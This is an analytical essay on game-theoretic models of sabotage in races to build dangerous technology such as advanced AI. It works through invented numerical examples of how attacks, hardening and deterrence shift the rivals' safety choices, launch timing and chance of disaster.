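Münster also considers players who are unusually easy to sabotage. In an equilibrium where every player attacks every other, those who are harder to damage are more likely to win, whatever their ability to do the work. A mediocre but well-protected project could then beat a brilliant one that is easy to disrupt. Chowdhury and Gürtler noted in 2015 that the theory of sabotage had not yet covered spending on defence.

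Having more rivals weakens the motive for sabotage. Effort improves a player's position against every rival, but damage to one rival also helps all the others, who did nothing to bring it about. In Münster's model, when all players are level, a unit of sabotage is worth as much as a unit of effort if there are two players, half as much if there are three, and a fifth as much if there are six. Limiting the number of competitors in a dangerous race, as Dziuda suggests, could therefore make sabotage more attractive to those that remain.

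### Holding back to avoid attack

In most of the models above, players choose effort and sabotage at the same time, and in Amegashie's 2012 model and Kräkel's they choose sabotage first, so no player can avoid an attack by visibly slowing down. In a contest with several rounds, players can do this because rivals see who is ahead before they attack. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Gürtler and Münster (2010) in which players work less in the early rounds to avoid taking the lead and becoming the target later. These players are responding to conditional sabotage, since the attack depends on a player's position.

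The incentive to hold back disappears if one player can build a lead too large to overturn before the last round, because attacking that player then achieves nothing. It also weakens if nobody can tell who is ahead. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) therefore recommend that the organiser of a contest keep early results secret, so that players have a reason to work hard from the start. In a race for dangerous technology, secrecy would likewise encourage a project to speed up if it had been going slowly to avoid attack.

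### When the ablest player is not the main target

Many technology races have only two serious competitors, so neither has to choose whom to sabotage. In a model by Deutscher and colleagues (2013), which the survey describes, the laggard sabotages more than the leader does. The laggard gets less out of productive work, so it puts less effort into work and more into sabotage.

*Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (Liu, Lu, Riyanto and colleagues, 2024) models a contest between two players in which sabotage removes a share of the victim's output rather than a fixed amount. It finds that the more productive player does not necessarily suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be heavier when the players' productivity is similar.

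In a simple contest of this kind, the motive for sabotage is strongest when the players are close. Suppose that each player's chance of winning is its share of total output, and that an attack destroys 10 percent of the victim's output. If the leader produces 4 and the laggard 1, an attack by the leader raises the leader's chance from 80 to 81.6 percent, and an attack by the laggard raises the laggard's chance from 20 to 21.7 percent. These gains are almost the same, so if sabotage costs both players the same, neither has much more reason to attack than the other. If both produce the same amount, an attack raises the attacker's chance from 50 to 52.6 percent.

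The most important difference between attacks is whether they do more damage to larger projects. Stealing a fixed number of machines does the same damage to a large project as to a small one, but corrupting software on every machine does more damage to the large project.

In other models, players have reason to attack a weak rival. Gürtler (2008) finds that when two teams compete and the members of each team depend on each other's work, a team may do best to aim all its sabotage at the opposing team's weakest member. Gürtler and Münster show that players may also try to eliminate weak rivals by attacking them early in a long contest.

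In Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage*, neither of two unequal players sabotages the other in equilibrium. The players first choose how large a prize to aim for, knowing that a larger target makes productive work more expensive, and then choose their levels of effort and sabotage.

### What lower effort could mean for safety

In these models, "effort" is whatever improves a player's chance of winning, and it isn't divided into development and testing. The models also don't include time. Lower effort means worse performance, which means a later finish only if the amount of work determines when the technology is ready. It therefore doesn't follow from these models that the threat of sabotage makes a dangerous race slower or safer.

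Suppose it does, and that a project does 7 units of development and 3 of testing. The threat of sabotage then reduces its total work from 10 units to 6. There are at least three ways to make the cut:

| Response | Development | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Protect testing | 3 | 3 |
| Cut both in proportion | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Protect development | 6 | 0 |

If "effort" means development alone, the project becomes slower and safer. This assumes that testing has its own budget or that the project would protect testing from cuts, and that slower development leaves more time for testing to find faults. A discouraged project might also become safer just by finishing later, without doing more testing itself, if outside research steadily makes the technology less dangerous, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

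If development and testing depend on the same staff and money, and sabotage or defence takes resources from each, the project does less of both. The effect on safety depends on how much testing the technology needs. If any version needs 3 units of testing, 1.8 is too little. If the need grows with the amount of development, the technology may be about as safe as before, because the ratio of testing to development is unchanged.

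This second reading assumes that players have a reason to do safety work besides winning, which the contest models do not include. A player that cares only about winning would test only if testing improved its performance, and would otherwise have no safety work to cut. Some testing does help a project win, because customers and armies don't want a product that fails, but testing for a disaster that would mostly harm other people may not. To include that kind of testing, a model must assume that players fear the disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues' model does. A project's response to sabotage would then depend on how much it fears the disaster compared with losing.

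Chowdhury and Gürtler consider contests in which effort is wasteful or harmful, as when employees flatter or bribe a manager to win a promotion. Sabotage can then benefit everyone else by discouraging the effort. Development in a dangerous race resembles this case if working faster adds to the danger, but testing doesn't, so the benefit depends on whether the threat discourages development or testing.

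The models also always have a winner, although Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that a patent race may not have one. The models therefore leave out the case in which sabotage stops every project from finishing.

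## How sabotage changes the leader's gap, its safety and who wins

Only the contest models include sabotage, and only the race models include a disaster. No published model appears to combine the three features needed to show what attacks do to safety: rivals can attack each other, they choose how careful to be, and they all suffer if the winner's technology fails.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, comes closest. It starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow most if both cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both sabotage. The paper then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, which all make the rivalry less stable. Finally, it adds existential risks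 that accumulate over time, which could give the two countries a reason to cooperate. RAND's summary of the paper does not mention the countries choosing how carefully to build the technology.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does include a choice about safety. Two states can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause, with none, but neither can attack the other. One possible outcome is called "Subversion", but it means only that the laggard races while the leader pauses. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* lists what players do in other models of races, such as lobbying, sharing information, monitoring and punishing each other, but does not list sabotage.

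The calculations that follow apply the formula of Armstrong and colleagues to invented attacks. They are an illustration and not a published result.

### An attack before the projects choose their safety

Suppose North has a capability of 1.2, South has 0.8, and enmity is 0.8. The gap is 0.4, so the leader's safety, which is the gap divided by enmity, is 0.5. Now suppose that sabotage lowers one side's capability, that both sides see the damage, and that only then do they choose their safety. The formula applies to whatever gap is left:

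| Damage | North's capability | South's capability | Gap left | Winner | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | North | 0.5 |
| South loses 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | North | 0.75 |
| North loses 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | North | 0.25 |
| North loses 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| North loses 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | South | 0.5 |

Each 0.1 of damage to North lowers the winner's safety by 0.125 until the two sides are level. Further damage raises safety again, because South is then ahead and its lead grows. The most dangerous attack is therefore a medium-sized one that makes the race even. An attack that does 0.8 of damage to North changes who wins but leaves the technology as safe as it would be with no attack.

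Some attacks would damage both sides. Barnett and Scher describe a ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks and the corruption of AI models and ends with the destruction of data centres or of the supply chain for AI chips. If North and South buy from the same suppliers, an attack on those suppliers might reduce each side's capability by 0.2, which would leave the gap and the winner's safety unchanged. But if both lose half their capability, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 and the winner's safety falls to 0.25. The formula leaves out any benefit from both projects finishing later.

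A third project can change these results a lot. Suppose East has a capability of 0.7. Without an attack, the winner's safety is still 0.5, because South is still second. If South loses 0.2, East becomes second, so North's lead grows only to 0.5 and its safety to 0.625, compared with 0.75 if East were not in the race. If North loses 0.8, South leads East by just 0.1, and the winner's safety is 0.125, compared with 0.5 without East. In the contest models, rivals mostly attack the most capable player, which in this example leaves South and East closely matched.

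Destroying East's project would make no difference here, because the formula uses only the best two projects. It could matter in Gan's model, where more research means faster development and the number of competitors affects how much research each one does. In Gan's scenario, each AI company chooses a research share of 50 percent when three companies race, but only 11 percent when two do.

Sabotage may also increase enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and an attack would probably make all three harder. In the formula, the winner's safety depends on the enmity of the side that is behind, because the leader chooses its safety so that the other side won't overtake it. If North loses 0.2 and only North becomes more hostile, the winner's safety is still 0.25. If North loses 0.8, it falls behind, and a rise in its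 enmity to 1 would then reduce South's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

When enmity is low, a leader can absorb some damage without becoming less careful. At an enmity of 0.2, a gap of 0.2 is enough for full safety, so North could lose 0.2 and still take every precaution.

### Who gains from an early attack

With a shared disaster, an attack can hurt the attacker even if it costs nothing to carry out.

Without an attack, North's expected payoff is 0.5 and South's is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If South's attack removes 0.2 of North's capability, North's payoff falls to 0.25 and South's falls to 0.05. South still loses the race, and the winning technology is more likely to cause a disaster. To gain anything, South has to remove more than 0.48 of North's capability. At exactly 0.48, South has a lead of 0.08 and a safety of 0.1, so its payoff is 0.1, the same as without an attack.

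An attack on South has the opposite effect. If South loses 0.2, North's payoff rises to 0.75 and South's to 0.15. The leader therefore has a reason to carry out small attacks, while the laggard should either attack on a large scale or not at all. In the contest model by Deutscher and colleagues, however, the laggard sabotages more.

South benefits from damage to its own project because the damage lets North be more careful, and a safe success by North is still worth 0.2 to South. South could get the same benefit without an attack by giving up some of its own capability. If it gave up 0.4, the gap would be 0.8, North would choose full safety, and South's payoff would double to 0.2.

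The Effective Altruism Forum post *pause from behind losing heroically* makes a similar argument about two projects racing to build superintelligence. In its model, a longer pause lowers the risk that the winner's system escapes control. Under certain conditions, the project that is behind does best to stop racing and signal this credibly to the leader. A secret pause would not help in the example above either, because North would still choose its level of safety as if South were close behind.

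All this holds only when enmity is below 1. At an enmity of 1, South gets nothing from North's success, so it neither benefits from its own setback nor suffers from a small attack on North. A government might also value its project for benefits that don't depend on being first, such as jobs or some military uses, and it would then count damage to the project as a loss.

### When a smaller gap makes the race safer

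In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, where firms can keep changing their speed, the same kind of attack could make the race safer.

Suppose the leader in their moderate-hazard example is at the threshold of safe capability and 0.5 ahead of the laggard, which is far enough for it to race. Sabotage then sets it back by 0.4, leaving it 0.4 below the threshold. The threshold rises at a speed of 0.5 and the leader can advance at 1, so it takes 0.8 units of time to get back. If the laggard also races during that time, the leader is only 0.1 ahead when it reaches the threshold again. Without the attack it would have raced, but now it will wait, provided it expects the laggard to slow down once they are level.

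The result also depends on how hostile the laggard is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, damage to the leader could reduce the shared risk if the laggard is very hostile, because the damage lets the laggard catch up and it no longer needs to gamble.

Like Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. But Roussel and colleagues allow for a catastrophe that would harm a state more than a safe victory would benefit it. If both states consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause, and modest damage to the leader need not start a race. They also describe a leader that pauses because it is confident of winning and afraid of catastrophe, while the laggard keeps racing. Damage to that leader could make it resume racing, since its confidence depended on its lead.

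### An attack after the projects have chosen their safety

So far, both sides have known about the damage when they chose their safety levels. Now suppose the attack comes as a surprise, after both have fixed those levels. North has a capability of 1.2 and a safety of 0.5, and South has a capability of 0.8 and a safety of 0.1. Both therefore score 0.7, and the leader wins ties.

If North then loses 0.2, its score falls to 0.5 and South wins. South's safety is only 0.1, which didn't matter while South was going to lose but now means a 90 percent chance of disaster. If the same damage had come early, North would have won with a safety of 0.25.

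More damage makes no further difference. If North loses 0.8 late in the race, South still wins with a safety of 0.1, whereas South would have chosen 0.5 after an early loss of that size. Late damage to South increases North's lead, but too late for North to take more care, so North's safety stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.75.

In the formula, the two scores are exactly equal, so even a tiny late loss would change the winner. Real rivals are unlikely to be so evenly matched. A leader with some margin left could still win after a small attack, but using the whole lead for testing removes that margin.

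South gains nothing from this surprise. Its expected payoff is 0.1 if it wins with a safety of 0.1, the same as if it had lost to North. North's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.02. A late attack like this is therefore easier to explain if it comes from a third party, or from an intelligence service whose plans South's engineers don't know about.

Suppose instead that South's engineers know about the coming attack and North's do not. South's engineers expect North's score to fall to 0.5, so they know South can win with less speed and can raise its safety to just under 0.3. South's payoff is then almost 0.3, and the chance of disaster is about 70 percent instead of 90.

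The outcome also improves if North finds out about the damage while it can still change its plans and South cannot. North can match South's score of 0.7 by cutting tests, which lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.3. North's payoff is then 0.3, compared with 0.02 if it lets South win. Here, cutting tests after an attack makes a disaster less likely, because otherwise South would win with hardly any safeguards. A regulator that stopped North from cutting tests but left South alone would make the outcome worse.

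An early attack that nobody notices has the same effect as a late one. If someone corrupts North's software in the first year and North never finds out, North will choose its safety as if it still had a capability of 1.2. The damage could also affect safety directly. If the corrupted software runs North's tests, North may believe that its safety is 0.5 when it is lower. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that each project gets exactly the safety it chooses.

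Real projects commit to different precautions at different times. A company can shorten its final tests right up to release, but it may have settled the basic design years earlier. An attack may therefore come in time to change the testing but too late to change the design.

### The variance of who wins

If *p* is the chance that South wins, the variance of who wins is *p*(1 − *p*). Without sabotage, North is sure to win the race in the example, so the variance is zero. Making the result less certain doesn't always make the race more dangerous.

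Suppose that each side has a 50 percent chance of suffering a loss, and that one side's luck doesn't affect the other's. Both see the damage before they choose their safety. There are four equally likely cases:

| Who suffers a loss | If the loss is 0.2 | If the loss is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | North wins, safety 0.5 | North wins, safety 0.5 |
| North only | North wins, safety 0.25 | South wins, safety 0.25 |
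| South only | North wins, safety 0.75 | North wins, safety 1 |
| Both | North wins, safety 0.5 | North wins, safety 0.5 |
| *Average safety* | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| *South's chance of winning* | 0 | 25% |
| *Variance of who wins* | 0 | 0.1875 |

Losses of 0.2 never change the winner. They make safety less predictable, but the good and bad cases cancel out, so average safety stays at 0.5.

With losses of 0.6, South wins a quarter of the time, so the variance rises to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Average safety also rises, entirely because of the case in which only South suffers a loss. South is then so far behind that North can take every precaution. When only North suffers a loss, the gap left is 0.2 in both columns, but the lead changes hands. The winner's safety depends on the size of the lead, not on who holds it, so South's victory is no more dangerous than North's would be.

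The same rise in variance can come with lower safety. Suppose North starts 0.7 ahead, so its safety is 0.875 without an attack, and each side may lose 0.8. South again wins only when North alone loses 0.8, so the variance is again 0.1875. But average safety now falls to about 0.72, because North's safety was already high and a loss for South could add little to it.

Who is at risk also matters. In the original example, if only North can suffer a loss of 0.6, South wins half the time and the variance is 0.25, the maximum possible. Average safety falls to 0.375 because South suffers no setbacks to offset the damage to North.

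The timing of the attack matters just as much. Suppose each side has a 50 percent chance of a surprise loss of 0.2 after safety is fixed. South wins if only North suffers the loss, so the variance is 0.1875, the same as with early losses of 0.6. But South's safety is 0.1 when it wins, so average safety is 0.4 instead of 0.5625.

In most of these examples, the projects know who will win by the time they choose how safe to be. Uncertainty about the winner can make them more careful, as it does for teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that, under most of the conditions it considers, races in which a small lead gives a large chance of winning are at least as dangerous as other races. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, moderate uncertainty about the technology makes pausing rational under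 a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be sure it would win by racing.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also finds that rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety if they are close. An attack whose damage everyone can see might reveal either a wide gap or a narrow one, so it could make the race safer or more dangerous.

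Sabotage cannot raise the variance of an even race, because *p*(1 − *p*) is at its maximum of 0.25 when each side has an even chance of winning. Suppose North and South both have a capability of 0.8, and each has a 50 percent chance of losing 0.2 before they choose their safety. Each still wins half the time, so the variance stays at 0.25, but the race becomes slightly safer. Without an attack, the winner's safety is zero. With these attacks, exactly one side suffers a loss half the time, which opens a gap of 0.2 and allows the winner a safety of 0.25, so average safety rises to 0.125.

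If only North is at risk, average safety is the same, but South's chance of winning rises to 75 percent and the variance falls to 0.1875. After visible damage to only one side, the winner is certain and the variance is zero. A race with odds of 55 to 45 already has a variance of 0.2475, so sabotage can make the result much less certain only when one side was the clear favourite.

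## How the danger of future sabotage leads a project to rush, harden or slow down

Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the winner's safety once both sides know how much damage an attack has done. The formula doesn't include time, so it doesn't show what a project does while it waits for an attack that may never come. A project under threat has to decide how many more months to spend on safety, knowing that an attack in any of those months could make it lose everything.

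The calculation below uses invented numbers for illustration and is not a published result. In the first version, the project chooses only its launch date. In later versions, it can also pay for hardening, or it faces an attacker that responds to how careful it is.

### When to stop working on safety

Suppose North has built a technology that would certainly cause a disaster if North launched it today. North can make it safer by working on it for *T* years first. The launch risk, meaning the chance that the launch causes a disaster, is then

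*x* = exp(−*aT*),

where *a* is the speed of safety work and exp(−*aT*) means 2.718 raised to the power −*aT*. If *a* = 1, the launch risk is 0.37 after one year and 0.14 after two.

Waiting has three costs. South may finish first, sabotage may destroy the project, and North values a success less the later it comes. Each cost has a constant yearly rate, and *k* is the sum of the three rates. A safe launch is worth 1 to North. North gets nothing if South preempts it, if sabotage stops it or if its own launch causes a disaster. Its expected payoff is therefore

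exp(−*kT*) × (1 − exp(−*aT*)).

The first part is the chance that North reaches launch, discounted for the delay. The second is the chance that the launch goes well.

North should keep working as long as the second part grows faster, in percentage terms, than the first part shrinks. The first part shrinks at the rate *k*. The second grows at the rate *a* × *x* / (1 − *x*), which is high at the start and falls as North removes more of the risk. North does best to launch when the two rates are equal:

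*a* × *x* / (1 − *x*) = *k*, which gives *x* = *k* / (*a* + *k*).

The time this takes is *T* = ln(1 + *a*/*k*) / *a*.

If *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.25, then after one year the chance of a good launch is growing at 58 percent a year and the loss from waiting is 25 percent a year, so North should keep waiting. After two years the chance is growing at only 16 percent a year, so North has waited too long. The best time to launch is after 1.61 years, when the two rates are equal and the launch risk is 0.20.

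The same trade-off appears in work unrelated to sabotage. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long people alive today should want to wait for a technology that might kill them or might cure their diseases. While they wait, people keep dying of ordinary causes. If a launch at the start would be certain to fail, and nobody dies after a successful launch, Bostrom's formula for the best date is the same as the one above, with the death rate in place of *k*.

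A value of 1 for *a* is roughly in line with one published scenario. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual level of spending cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan chose that number, rather than measuring it, so that the model would reproduce a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which strict regulation cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent.

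### Rushing to finish before an attack

In the example, *k* is 0.25, made up of 0.20 for South's arrival and 0.05 for discounting. If North also faces a sabotage rate of 0.25 that it can do nothing about, *k* doubles to 0.50, and North launches after 1.10 years instead of 1.61. This raises the launch risk from 0.20 to 0.33.

Launch risk overstates the danger somewhat, because a project that never launches cannot cause a disaster. Without the threat, North has a 72 percent chance of launching before South, so the overall chance that North causes a disaster is 0.72 × 0.20, or about 0.145. With the threat, North has only a 61 percent chance of launching, but the overall chance of disaster still rises to 0.203.

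If North had ignored the threat and kept to its original date, it would have had a 48 percent chance of launching, and the overall chance of disaster would have been 9.7 percent. The attacks alone would therefore have made a disaster less likely. But North rushes in response to the threat, which makes a disaster more likely than if there were no threat at all.

As the sabotage rate rises, North launches sooner, and its overall chance of causing a disaster climbs towards about 0.37. North can shorten its schedule almost as fast as South can increase the danger of sabotage, so the attacks never stop enough launches to offset the added risk from rushing.

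The total chance of disaster includes disasters caused by South. If some project always finishes, and every project that finishes has the same launch risk, the chance of a disaster equals that risk. The threat of sabotage raises it from 0.20 to 0.33 if South faces the same threat and hurries as much as North. If a successful attack on North ended the whole race, the chance would be about 0.26, still higher than the 0.20 without sabotage.

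The timing of the threat matters as much as its size, because North compares the two rates at the moment of launch. A sabotage rate of 0.25 that lasts only for the first six months may destroy the project, but if North survives, it still launches after 1.61 years, because it has no reason to hurry once the danger has passed. Suppose instead that South cannot attack for the first 1.2 years, perhaps because it needs that long to get access to North's systems. North then launches at exactly 1.2 years, with a launch risk of 0.30. So North rushes when the threat comes during the last stage of the work and North cannot reduce it by behaving differently.

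### Hardening, and when it crowds out safety

North could spend some of its resources on protection instead. Suppose this takes a fifth of its safety work, so *a* falls from 1 to 0.8. Whether North ends up safer depends on how well the protection works:

| | Sabotage rate | *k* | Years to launch | Launch risk | North's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.385 |
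| Effective hardening | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.62 | 0.27 | 0.447 |
| Weak hardening | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.28 | 0.36 | 0.360 |

Effective hardening lowers the launch risk even though North does less safety work each year, because North can work for longer. Weak hardening raises the risk, although North takes longer to launch than it would with no hardening, so a longer schedule doesn't necessarily mean that North is being more careful.

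North would choose the effective kind and refuse the weak kind. This is no coincidence. Let *R* stand for *k* / *a*. Putting the best launch date into the payoff gives

(*R* / (1 + *R*))^*R* × 1 / (1 + *R*),

which falls whenever *R* rises. The launch risk is *R* / (1 + *R*), which rises with *R*. Any hardening that makes North better off must therefore lower *R*, and anything that lowers *R* also lowers the launch risk. Against a threat that North cannot influence, then, a project that chooses its own defences chooses only those that make its technology safer.

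Hardening crowds out safety when it cuts *a* by a larger percentage than it cuts *k*. In the example *a* falls by 20 percent, so to avoid this *k* has to fall below 0.40, which means cutting the sabotage rate by more than 40 percent, from 0.25 to below 0.15. The sabotage rate has to fall by a larger percentage than the safety work because sabotage accounts for only half of the pressure on North. If the sabotage rate started below 0.0625, even perfect protection would not make up for losing a fifth of the safety work.

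A project might harden anyway because a government orders it to. The officials who set the rules may care mostly about keeping secrets, or may overestimate the threat. The project still has to find the staff and money to comply. If it takes them from safety work and the protection turns out to be weak, the result is the one in the last row of the table.

The effect of hardening depends on what the project gives up for it. Suppose North can build a protected site without permanently taking anyone off safety work, but has to stop that work while it moves. The site cuts the sabotage rate to 0.05, and *a* stays at 1. North would accept a delay of up to about six months, during which the old sabotage rate still applies, and would then choose a launch risk of 0.23. Burying a site, as some nuclear programmes have done, may be closer to this case if different engineers do the digging and the testing.

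In this calculation, even perfect hardening that took no effort away from safety work would not bring the launch risk below 0.20. It would remove the sabotage rate, but North would still be racing South, as it was before the threat. This limit assumes that hardening doesn't slow South, though better security might do so by stopping South from copying North's ideas. If it removed the threat of sabotage and halved South's arrival rate, the launch risk would fall to 0.16, even if North lost a fifth of its safety work.

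Copying could account for much of a lagging country's progress. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a country six months behind the leader in AI gets 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. But secrecy can reduce safety. In Gan's model of competing AI companies, if every company publishes its findings at once, none can get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Real companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves, so they would get less of this benefit.

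### Slowing down because the rival is slower too

In the cases so far, sabotage threatened only North, or threatened South without affecting when South might finish. If both sides sabotage each other, South's project may also be set back, which gives North more time.

Suppose mutual sabotage adds 0.05 a year to North's danger but halves South's arrival rate from 0.20 to 0.10. Then *k* is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20, less than the 0.25 without sabotage. North works for 1.79 years, and its launch risk falls from 0.20 to 0.17. Its overall chance of causing a disaster falls from 0.145 to 0.127.

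The condition is that sabotage reduces South's arrival rate by more than it raises North's own chance of being attacked. If mutual sabotage were as intense as the threat in the earlier example, 0.25 a year, halving South's arrival rate would not be enough. *k* would be 0.40 and the launch risk 0.29. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race makes each side speed up. That is more plausible if the threats rarely turn into attacks, because then each side's restraint protects the other while adding little to either side's chance of being attacked.

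*Agreements Have a Clock* studies a pause between two countries, either of which might secretly resume development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but only 5.74 months two years later. The other country therefore has less time to notice and respond, and has to pay for more monitoring. Both countries can gain from the pause for up to 18.9 months. That limit would rise to 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but if it cost twice as much, the pause would not work even at the start. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the original limit to 25.5 months.

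In the calculation, South's arrival rate would start low and rise. North would keep working until that rate matched the shrinking benefit of more safety work, so a temporary lull helps only if it lasts into the final stage. If South were certain not to finish for one year, North would still launch after 1.61 years. If South were certain not to finish for two years, North would launch at the two-year mark with a risk of 0.14.

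Neither side needs to threaten sabotage to sustain such a pause. In Gan's game, a country that discovers cheating restarts its own development. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the prospect of both firms racing later can give them a reason to hold back now.

### Slowing down to avoid an attack

North has a more direct reason to slow down if care reduces the risk of sabotage. Suppose South leaves North alone until the launch, looks at how dangerous the technology is, and then attacks with a probability of 0.8 times the launch risk. If the launch risk is 0.5, South attacks with a probability of 0.4, and if North has removed all the risk, South never attacks. An attack leaves North with nothing. Its payoff becomes

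exp(−*kT*) × (1 − *x*) × (1 − 0.8*x*),

with *k* back at 0.25. Safety work now helps North twice, by making the technology more likely to work and by making an attack less likely. North waits 2.09 years instead of 1.61, and its launch risk falls from 0.20 to about 0.12. South then attacks about one time in ten. North's overall chance of causing a disaster is 0.073, half of what it was without the threat.

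North takes more care here only because doing so makes an attack less likely. If South attacked at launch with a fixed probability of 10 percent, North's payoff would fall by 10 percent whatever date it chose, so it would still launch after 1.61 years with a risk of 0.20. The same amount of sabotage can therefore make a project rush if the danger grows with every month of work, have no effect on its timing or care if the danger comes once and doesn't depend on what the project does, and make it more careful if the danger depends on the launch risk. In published models of states that disrupt a rising rival, the target responds in a related way, moderating its growth to avoid being attacked.

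Hardening can make the technology more dangerous when the threat of sabotage depends on how safe the technology is, because a project may harden to escape the pressure that made it careful. Under South's conditional threat, North's payoff is 0.468. If North could make itself immune by giving up a fifth of its safety work, it would, because its payoff would rise to 0.487. Its launch risk would then roughly double, to 0.24. The rule that freely chosen hardening always makes the technology safer therefore holds only when the threat doesn't depend on that safety.

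Barnett and Scher say that mutual threats would be stable only if each side remained able to sabotage the other's project. They warn that even then, states could build a system that nobody controls.

### If the rival responds

The calculation holds South's arrival rate fixed, but South can also speed up or slow down. If South faces the same sabotage as North, it may cut its own safety work by a similar amount and finish sooner. If that raises South's arrival rate from 0.20 to 0.30, then at a sabotage rate of 0.25, North's *k* is 0.60 and its launch risk is 0.38 instead of 0.33. Successful attacks on South would slow it down and so lower North's launch risk.

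If North slows down, South might too, but probably by less. When one company in Gan's model adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. They race mainly to win. A month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083, so some pressure must outweigh that benefit for the companies to race as fast as Gan assumes. Impatience and each company's disregard for the danger to its rivals explain only 0.0075 of that pressure, and the contest explains the rest.

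North's caution can be dangerous if its rival doesn't slow down too. When North waits 2.09 years to avoid an attack, South's chance of finishing first rises from 28 to 34 percent. South also gets to launch if it attacks North successfully. The conditional threat reduces the total risk of disaster from both projects only if South's own launch risk is below about 0.55. If South is more reckless than that, forcing North to wait increases the total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* has a similar result without sabotage. In its scenario, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because the other country can catch up late in the race, when the technology is most powerful.

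Whether rivals slow down together also depends on what they believe about each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance the frontier until deciding to stop for good. Only advancing creates danger, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep earning money from what they have built. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If they see each other's decisions immediately, neither will pass a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

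The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. In one version, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two sensible firms will very probably stop when it is high. In between, both outcomes are possible, and better information can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

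Sabotage encourages secrecy and could also destroy this trust, because a firm that has been attacked may conclude that its rival will never stop, even if the rival only wanted to slow the firm down.

### Costs, and harm to outsiders

North pays nothing for its project in the calculation. If it had to pay to start, the threat of sabotage might stop it from starting. North expects a payoff of 0.535 without the threat and 0.385 with a sabotage rate of 0.25, so if starting costs 0.45, the project is worthwhile only without the threat. This is one way the threat of sabotage could prevent a dangerous technology, rather than only change how carefully someone builds it. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects MAIM to work this way.

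Once North has spent the 0.45, it cannot recover the money whether it succeeds or not, so the cost no longer affects the launch date and the threat can only make North hurry. A threat that might have deterred a project before construction can therefore make it more dangerous afterwards.

North hurries more if it has to keep paying costs until the launch. If each year of work costs a tenth of what success is worth, North launches at a risk of 0.28 without the threat of sabotage and 0.40 with it. A security force that North pays every year is one such cost, so it can make North hurry more even if it takes no one away from safety work.

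The calculation also assumes that a disaster is no worse for North than losing the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* criticises older models of research races for a similar assumption, that a firm can lose only what it invested. If a disaster is instead as bad for North as a safe launch is good, with a payoff of −1, and South's technology is harmless, North's launch risk halves, to 0.10 without the sabotage threat and 0.17 with it.

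But if South's technology has an even chance of causing a disaster, and South launches whenever North fails to, North's launch risk is 0.14 without the threat and 0.24 with it. Waiting no longer protects North from disaster, because South may cause one. The threat of sabotage makes North less careful in both cases, but here from a lower starting point.

Outsiders would usually want more care than any of this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that two players who each count only their own losses ignore half of the harm to the pair, even without counting anyone else's losses. Someone who doesn't mind which project wins has much less reason to hurry. In Bostrom's model, people who would otherwise live for another 40 years on average lose about 2.5 percent a year by waiting. If that were the only loss from waiting, and safety work went as fast as it does in the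 example, they would want North to wait about 3.7 years and launch at a risk of 0.02.

### If safety work speeds up or waiting is dangerous

A constant *a* means that each year of safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk. In reality, a month of work may be worth more late in a project than early on. Bostrom expects safety work to be most valuable just after a system is ready to launch, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work, and less valuable once the easier problems are solved. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also finds that doing safety research first is not always best, because stronger AI models can make the research more productive and early lessons may not apply to later models.

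If so, the threat of an attack in the final few months is worse than calculated, because North would cut the months in which it learns the most. But a project that has finished building can move its resources to safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a project that pauses and gives its research computing power to safety learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. If *a* rose that much in the example, with a sabotage rate of 0.25, North's launch risk would be 0.19, slightly lower than with no threat and the original *a*.

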